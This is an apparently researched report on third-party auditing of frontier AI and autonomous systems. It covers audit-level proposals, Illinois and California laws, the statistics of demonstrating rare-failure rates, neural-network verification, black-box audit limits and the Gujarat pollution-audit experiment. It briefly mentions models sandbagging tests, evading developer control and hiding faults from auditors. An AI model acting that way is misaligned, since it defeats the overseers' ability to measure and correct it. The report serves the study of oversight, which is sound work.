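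At level 2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They still assume that the parts of the company they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

Level 3 auditors would follow major decisions as the company makes them. They would also account for its computing power, because heavy unexplained use could point to an undisclosed model. Someone other than the company would have to pay them. Brundage and colleagues accept that an outsider who expects the company to take every chance to cheat would still not rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high.

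Level 4 is for that outsider. It borrows from arms control treaty verification, and could let the United States and China confirm that each other's developers follow agreed safety rules. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers would check the same facts, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing.

Current practice is at or below the bottom of this scale. Most outside evaluators have black-box access, which falls short of level 1 because it covers only the version that customers use. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of Anthropic's report among the first audits to reach level 1. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so they were partly judging their own employer's work. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

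They expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. Levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027 if large investments began soon. These dates are guesses, and the paper describes the costs as loose estimates "with very high uncertainty". Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

The most useful part of the proposal may be its list of what each level would miss. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with a public that believes an audit rules out fraud. Stating the level and its gaps in each report could make that mistake less common.

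### What Illinois requires

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The requirement applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. California and New York use the same revenue threshold in their frontier AI laws but don't require audits.

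The Act covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of people to harm themselves, one at a time, would fall outside this definition.

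From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. It must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from using models inside the company. Each large developer must also hire an independent third party to conduct an audit every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

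Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety.

Brundage and colleagues want stricter conditions than these. No single client could provide a large share of an auditor's income, auditing would be separate from consulting, and people who move between auditors and developers would face a waiting period. Illinois has no such rules, but it does require the report to disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

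**Access.** The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. The Act has no specific provision for testing the model, examining its weights or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that some of these are reasonably necessary, but a developer could offer only documents and argue that they are enough. The Act therefore doesn't guarantee even the black-box access of level 1.

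The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements to the developer's compliance processes. It must also assess the internal controls in detail, name the people who took part, and describe the methods they used and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

**Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in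 that version too. A separate clause exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators apparently expected officials to have some, though the Act does not explain how they would get them.

**Penalties.** A developer faces a fine if it skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. The maximum first fine is about what a level 2 audit costs, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, so a company that compared only those two amounts would have little reason to pay for a thorough audit rather than skip it, though companies presumably also care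 about the publicity.

### Compliance and safety

An auditor can find that a company substantially complied with its safety framework without establishing that its model is safe. Suppose a company commits in its framework to add safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Its newest model cannot do that, but it can greatly speed up the work of a trained biologist. The auditor confirms that the company ran the promised tests and published the results, and that the model stayed below the threshold. The auditor then reports substantial compliance without having to consider whether the threshold should have been lower.

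In the terms used for the robotaxi, this is verification against a requirement that the company wrote. The Act lists the topics the framework must cover, but the developer decides what to say about them. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. The public can read and criticise the framework, which somewhat limits this incentive.

The audit required by the Illinois Act covers only the section on frameworks, transparency reports and audits, because the text refers to "the requirements of this Section". The duties to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could find substantial compliance at a company that had failed to report an incident. Two summaries written by lawyers for clients, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate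 Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), instead describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act.

The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This brings the audit closer to checking safety itself. If a company has announced that its model poses no such risk, an auditor who takes the clause seriously has to ask whether that is true, and may need to test the model to find out. A cautious auditor could instead confirm that the company had some reasonable basis for the statement. It will not be clear which reading auditors adopt until the first audits are done.

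Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model, but the audit is annual, so a model could be in use for months before an auditor examines how the company handled it. The Act also has no procedure for stopping a release because of a bad audit.

### California, the EU and the White House

California has started by setting standards for AI auditors, through two laws its governor signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing these organizations, for example over conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports or poor cybersecurity. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards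 for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. A developer that hires one may pay market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system passed an audit, but the law calls this "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

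The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early draft went much further than the enacted law. It would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, the court would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have had to prove otherwise. Companies would have had a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Both incentives are weaker under the enacted law.

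Illinois requires audits but does not approve the auditors. California plans to create a list of approved auditors for voluntary audits. A developer covered by the Illinois law could choose its auditor from California's list, though neither law requires that.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for evaluations of models rather than audits of compliance. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. If a model could pose large-scale risks, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as a similar one the company has already assessed, and when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

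The second exception is realistic, but it removes the check when evaluators are in short supply. However, the code covers more kinds of harm than the American laws. Brundage and colleagues judged that it fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They found that the California and New York laws, on which Illinois modelled its own, only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour and leave out social harms.

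The White House has relied on promises from the companies. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord that contained four commitments but set no dates for them. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) sets out the timetable they agreed on in early December. By the end of 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

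The accord could put auditors inside these companies a year before Illinois requires it. However, it is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the auditor could start work before the company has settled the standards the auditor is supposed to audit.

In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each create a federal regulator for frontier AI, but none is law. Illinois already lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if Illinois officials designate them as substantially equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must include independent audits.

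### Finding auditors and a standard

The most immediate objection is that too few people can do this work. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois conditions to shrink the pool of candidates considerably, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the companies that need auditing, often because they used to work there.

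Supporters answer that there is time to train more auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* put the gap between the law's passage and the first audits at roughly a year and a half. Firms can also combine their skills. A large accounting firm could lead an audit and subcontract the technical tests to specialists, and a former employee of a developer could advise on one narrow question without leading the work. Illinois permits this, since an auditor can qualify through experience of contracting with experts. The lead firm could become a front for a subcontractor with conflicts of interest, which is one reason to make the lead auditor sign the report. This reply is reasonable for Illinois, but it doesn't help the six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors within weeks.

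Critics also point out that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Illinois tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover how to collect evidence and reach a conclusion, but not how well a filter must work or how dangerous a model is allowed to be. Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted set of criteria for frontier AI is detailed enough. AEF-1, a first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers evaluators' conduct, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and keeping payment separate from results, but does not specify how safe a model should be.

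They reply that audits can begin with the company's own commitments, existing regulations and good practice elsewhere in the industry, and that fixing detailed rules too early would lock in immature methods. California's law likewise requires its agency to keep revising its criteria. The argument is a fair defence of auditing whether companies keep their promises, but it is less convincing for anyone who wants to compare two companies, because the one that promised less may get the cleaner report.

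The hardest objection to answer seems to be that the companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor may hope for next year's contract even if this year's fee is fixed in advance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They propose remedies including standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A later section covers the evidence on who pays.

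Limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client are difficult to apply when there are so few clients. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A specialist firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get almost 17 per cent of its fees from each. Firms with other business would stay under the limit more easily, but they are less likely to have the expertise.

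Brundage and colleagues argue against relying on governments to do the audits, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and because it would concentrate power over AI in one place. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. A public body could also assign private auditors to companies and collect the fees, which would remove the companies' choice of auditor and require far fewer experts in government. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies to hire theirs. The published timetable includes no role for anyone else in choosing those auditors.

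## What calculation and theory show about testing and auditing

A good autonomous system rarely fails dangerously, so even an independent checker with full access may need an impractical amount of testing to tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Before any testing starts, simple mathematics can show how much a claim would need. The mathematics is mostly settled, but people dispute whether its assumptions fit real systems.

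### How many miles without a failure

Suppose a driverless car has the same small probability F of killing someone in every mile, and that one mile has no effect on the next. The probability of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below F, a tester needs so many miles that a car with rate F would have only a 1 − C chance of completing them without a death. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so:

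n = −ln(1 − C) / F

At 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs about three times the distance in which a car with rate F would cause one death on average, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to American roads, where people died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, by the same reasoning the total would rise to about 435 million miles.

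The 95 per cent confidence means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, not that the car has a 95 per cent chance of being as safe as a human driver.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for more common events and for stronger claims.

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
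|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20 per cent better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

Some critics dispute the inputs. One, on the blog Driverless Future, objects to counting deaths instead of fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. That correction is reasonable, but it lowers the human rate by about 8 per cent, and a lower rate takes more miles to match, so the 275 million miles becomes roughly 300 million. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculated that "only millions" of miles would typically be enough to validate a target for fatal crashes, but that Sweden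 would require 1.9 billion because human drivers there have so few fatal crashes.

Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, asked on a mailing list why anyone would test only 100 cars. By his calculation, 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied there, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before it puts large numbers of cars on the road. The driving record of 100,000 cars can provide evidence that they were safe, but only after the public has taken the risk. Robotaxi companies have expanded in this way, and a later section examines their records.

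The formula also applies to software audits. Suppose a fault in a diagnostic program appears once in 10,000 uses, and an auditor runs 3,000 randomly chosen tests. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent, so the auditor will probably miss it. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If hospitals use the program a million times a year, the fault will appear about 100 times a year.

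Strictly speaking, a software update returns the count of test miles to zero, because the formula applies to one unchanging system. If a company with 100 test cars released new software every six weeks, each version would cover about 2.5 million miles at Kalra and Paddock's pace. That would be enough to support the claim about crashes in the first row of the table, but not the claims about injuries or deaths. Resetting the count is too strict when an update changes very little, but counting any of the old miles requires a reason to think that the new version is no worse.

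### The 1993 argument about very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined the common requirement that critical aircraft systems have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Such a strict requirement can be justified because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

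If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years with a single copy.

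Finding and fixing faults during testing gives diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated running time before the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later fixes remove rarer ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also add a new fault, and there is no upper limit on the harm a bad fix can do.

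Other kinds of evidence provide limited assurance. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next program will not be sufficiently reliable, which is far too high for an aircraft. Having separate teams build several versions and using the majority output helps, but the teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

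Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could demonstrate such reliability for complex software before use, even if the engineers had achieved it. They advised designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. An early edition of the aviation standard DO-178C set no numerical target for software errors because no available method could confirm one, which helps explain why the standard lists objectives for the development process instead.

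The safety target for cars is easier to meet than the one for aircraft. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate for human driving is about 270 per billion hours, so the gap between what testing can show and what the public needs is much smaller for robotaxis, but still too large for road tests alone to have justified the first launches.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Bayesian methods use evidence gathered before a road test to give each possible failure rate of the car a starting probability, then update this distribution as results come in. Few engineers can justify a complete starting distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that requires much less. An assessor makes one or two statements that the evidence can support, and the method uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

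Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any road test, that the car causes at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. The method assigns the other 10 per cent to a car barely more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the unsafe car most likely to complete a long test without a death. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human death rate and ε is the target rate. Raising the odds by the required factor of 19/9 takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is only 10 per cent confident starts at 1 to 9 and must raise the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

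Most of the saving therefore comes from the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving it from simulations and from proofs about a simple backup system that can stop the car. They do not show that a starting confidence of 90 per cent is justified for any real car. The maker will usually supply this evidence, so an independent validator may achieve more by examining it than by driving more miles. Strigini, who helped develop the method, says that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the assessor's starting confidence.

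Zhao and colleagues' method can also lose its advantage and require more miles than Kalra and Paddock's after a fleet has caused deaths. In their example, a fleet had caused 43 deaths, and the claim to be supported was a death rate 20 per cent below the human one. Their method required about 79 billion miles, even with 90 per cent starting confidence, while Kalra and Paddock's required 5 billion.

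The basic calculations also treat miles as independent, which is doubtful when a fleet repeats the same streets. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt that assumption. Poor records are a further weakness. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log gives only the total of four failures, the assessor cannot tell how many were missed dangers. They found that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

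Bayesian methods also give a better answer to the question about updates. Suppose the old version of the car has driven 69 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is certain the new version is at least as safe needs no further miles, one who is 99 per cent sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80 per cent sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had direct evidence that the old version met its safety target and has only a comparison with it for the new version. A small doubt about an update can therefore require more testing than the original approval did, which makes a careful check of the change itself very valuable.

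Moving an unchanged car to new conditions raises a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that was tested in winter and must then be assessed for summer, when there is less bad weather. With 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The benefit of more winter testing levels off because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

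### Simulation, near-misses and minor crashes

The usual reply to these large numbers is that testers can count crashes instead of waiting for deaths. Peter Bishop argued on a mailing list for safety engineers that about a million miles would show whether a driverless car crashes more often than a human driver. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, accepted this figure provided that the cars encounter the same range of driving conditions as the human drivers, and with the same frequency. A robotaxi that avoids motorways and heavy snow does not meet that requirement unless the testers compare it with people driving on the same streets in the same weather.

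Predicting deaths from minor crashes also requires a stable ratio between the two. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A driverless car might rarely bump into anything while parking but occasionally fail to see a stopped lorry at high speed. If it had half as many crashes as human drivers but each was four times as likely to kill, it would cause twice as many deaths. Kalra and Paddock also cite an estimate that 60 per cent of crashes go unreported, so a company that records every scrape will look worse than it should against official figures for human drivers.

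Near-misses are more frequent than crashes, but analysts have to decide what would have happened otherwise. If a safety monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Analysts can simulate the same moments without the braking, but they must guess how the other drivers would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad warn that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive. The number of times a human safety driver takes over is also hard to interpret, because it can fall when the car improves or when the company chooses easier routes. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in these takeovers useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims.

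Simulation could save the most time. Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a car once every million miles, and the car hits the child in 1 of every 1,000 simulations of that event. Multiplying these rates gives one such collision per billion miles. Confirming that rate on the road would take several billion miles of driving. Adding the rates for every type of dangerous situation gives an overall collision rate. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million.

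That estimate depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If real children move less predictably than simulated ones and the car would hit 1 in 50, the estimate is too low by a factor of 20. It also leaves out every situation that nobody thought to simulate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that thorough testing of a complete system may be feasible where a realistic simulation exists, but treats road vehicles as a hard case because they constantly interact with varied surroundings.

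These methods are better at rejecting a car than at approving one. A high rate of minor crashes or simulated collisions can show within weeks that a car is unsafe, but a low rate supports a claim about deaths only if the assumed ratio of minor crashes to deaths is correct, the test conditions represent real driving, and the simulator is accurate.

### Why learned systems are hard to inspect

These calculations mostly ignore how the system works inside. With conventional software, engineers can also study the design. Zhao and colleagues say that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes assurance depend more on testing. Machine-learning systems are inscrutable for three main reasons.

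Self-driving cars have no complete specification. Programmers can write a rule for stopping at red lights, but nobody can write one that picks out every pedestrian in a camera image. Engineers instead train the system on labelled examples, which are the closest thing to a specification of what a pedestrian looks like. These examples leave out any kind of pedestrian that nobody photographed.

The aircraft engineers described earlier can trace a requirement to particular lines of code, but a neural network has no readable link between a requirement and the mechanism that meets it. A neural network is a learned system made of layers of simple calculating units called neurons. Each of its decisions depends on a huge number of weights, and each weight contributes to many decisions. Retraining can change all the weights, so an analyst's explanation of one version may not fit the next.

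There are also too many possible inputs to test. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can take 256 values, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. Engineers testing a physical structure can infer how it will behave in cases they haven't tested, since a bridge that holds a ten-tonne lorry will also hold a nine-tonne one. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that digital systems lack this continuity, so a program can handle one input correctly and fail on a very similar one. This was already true of conventional software, but an engineer could at least read the code to find where its behaviour changes.

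One way around the problem is to pair the learned system with a simple monitor that can bring the car to a safe stop, and to verify the monitor by conventional means. This works well for enforcing limits on speed or steering. It helps less when the learned system fails to see a pedestrian, because the monitor would have to recognise the pedestrian itself.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs without testing each one. The checker describes a set of inputs and a property the output should have, and a program tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find an input for which it fails.

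A toy braking network takes an input x that runs from 0, for a distant obstacle, to 1, for a very close one. One neuron outputs x. Another outputs x − 0.5 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The braking command is the first output minus the second, and it must never be negative. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so a crude calculation puts the command between −0.5 and 1, which doesn't show whether the network meets the requirement.

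The program then splits the problem at x = 0.5. Below that point, the second neuron outputs 0, so the command lies between 0 and 0.5. Above it, the first neuron outputs at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so the command cannot be negative either. These two calculations cover every possible input. In a network with 300 such neurons, the number of combinations could reach 2³⁰⁰, so practical tools need bounds tight enough to make most splits unnecessary.

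ACAS Xu, a well-known real example, is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that researchers have defined ten properties for these networks, which make 186 separate problems. Some originally took days or never finished. The 2026 competition allowed just under two minutes for each.

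The best tool in the competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Two people wrote the runner-up in two months, largely with an AI coding agent. These results are impressive but are little evidence of how the tools would perform on the largest systems in use, because the researchers who propose the problems often choose or simplify them to suit the tools. The largest network had 138 million weights and other parameters, but some of its problems involved changing only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are harder to verify. The two in the benchmark devoted to them had at most 76,000 parameters, whereas leading language models have many billions.

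The properties are also narrow. Many concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an image's pixels never change the network's answer. One image classifier in the competition labelled about 84 per cent of its test images correctly, but the best tool could prove the answer both correct and robust for only 66 per cent. Even a complete proof would not show that a car recognises a pedestrian in an unusual costume, because nobody knows how to write that requirement in terms of pixels.

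The tools make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth and one from the winner. Rounding errors can also change the verdict when an input lies very close to the boundary. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that an auditor would not have to trust the tool.

### What a black-box audit can and cannot establish

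An auditor who sees only a system's outputs can still measure a defined quantity with known precision. Fairness audits, which compare how a system treats different groups of people, are one example. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) applies statistical tests that let an auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while limiting the risk of a wrong verdict. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method that chooses informative queries. In its designers' tests on hate speech detection and on guessing people's professions, the method needed about a tenth as many queries as ordinary sampling. The designers warn that a model can meet the chosen fairness measure and still cause substantial harm that the measure does not capture.

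Rare faults are harder to measure. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that an auditor needs at least ln(1/η)/ε random queries to find a fault that appears in a fraction ε of tests, with a chance η of missing it. This is the same formula that gives the number of failure-free miles required.

The problem becomes worse when test conditions differ from real use. In Srivastava's example, a self-driving car rarely encounters snow in testing, but its owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. Suppose snow appears in 1 of every 10,000 tests and the auditor runs 1,000. The chance that none of them includes snow is about 90 per cent, and in that case the auditor cannot distinguish a car that copes with snow from one that always fails in it. Srivastava's formula gives a worst-case average error of at least 0.23 for any risk estimate based on these tests,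 on a scale from 0 for a car that never fails to 1 for a car that always does.

An auditor who knows that snow matters can avoid this limit by testing in snow, so independent knowledge of where and how people will use a system may be worth more than thousands of extra random tests. Choosing each query based on earlier answers helps much less if those answers contain no clue about where the fault lies. Srivastava and *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) also prove that, under certain conditions, a fault can be so well concealed that no practical amount of black-box testing would find it. These results describe the worst case, and a later section covers trials of auditing methods on actual models.

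Srivastava also calculates what white-box access could add. If an auditor can build a probe that detects from the system's internals when it has entered a dangerous state, then (18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η) samples are enough to estimate the real risk to within r, with a chance η of a larger error. The probe's quality, γ, ranges from just above 0 for a nearly useless probe to 1 for a perfect one. With a perfect probe, about 39,000 samples would give the risk to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, and a probe of half that quality would need four times as many. The calculation does not show how to build a good probe. In it, the white-box auditor also has samples from real operation, which the black-box auditor lacks. Part of the advantage therefore comes from these samples, which a developer could share without revealing the system's weights.

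## Studies of how auditors and audited firms behave

An auditor chosen and paid by the firm it audits gains by passing that firm. A client who gets a bad report can hire someone else next year, and other firms may hear that the auditor is strict. Thorough work also costs more, and a client who only wants a pass has no reason to pay for it. Auditors also have a reason to be strict, because they fear losing their licence or reputation. Researchers can't tell from theory alone which pressures are stronger, but they can test two predictions. Auditors should be more lenient when clients can easily switch, and the same auditor should become stricter when someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays it.

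The best studies of how auditors and audited firms behave come from factories and car garages. Studies of audited algorithms are newer and weaker. They mostly describe what auditors and companies did, and have no comparison group.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

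*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the required samples.

The researchers worked with the board for two years, 2009 and 2010, and included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this type of audit. They chose 233 at random for a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

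- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

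Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old arrangement, where the auditors did not expect to be checked. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' figures with a second measurement of the same pollutants at the same plants.

Under the old arrangement, auditors greatly understated pollution. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, they reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as only just within it. The colleges found 59 per cent of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported 84.5 per cent of readings as within the limits, compared with 55.7 per cent for the colleges, so auditors wrongly passed nearly 29 readings in every 100.

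The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 in 100, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. The result closely fits the prediction. Differences in honesty between audit firms cannot explain it, because some firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them.

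About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four researchers' own research network, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The changes in air pollution and in the share of readings within the limits were too small to distinguish from chance.

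The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement, which fits how the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board warned the plant of closure or ordered its utilities cut off in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 10 per cent for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to accurate reports only where the board was likely to act on them.

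The experiment cannot show which part of the new arrangement was responsible for the results, because every treated plant got all the parts together and there were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some repeat measurements. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor would have reason to skip it.

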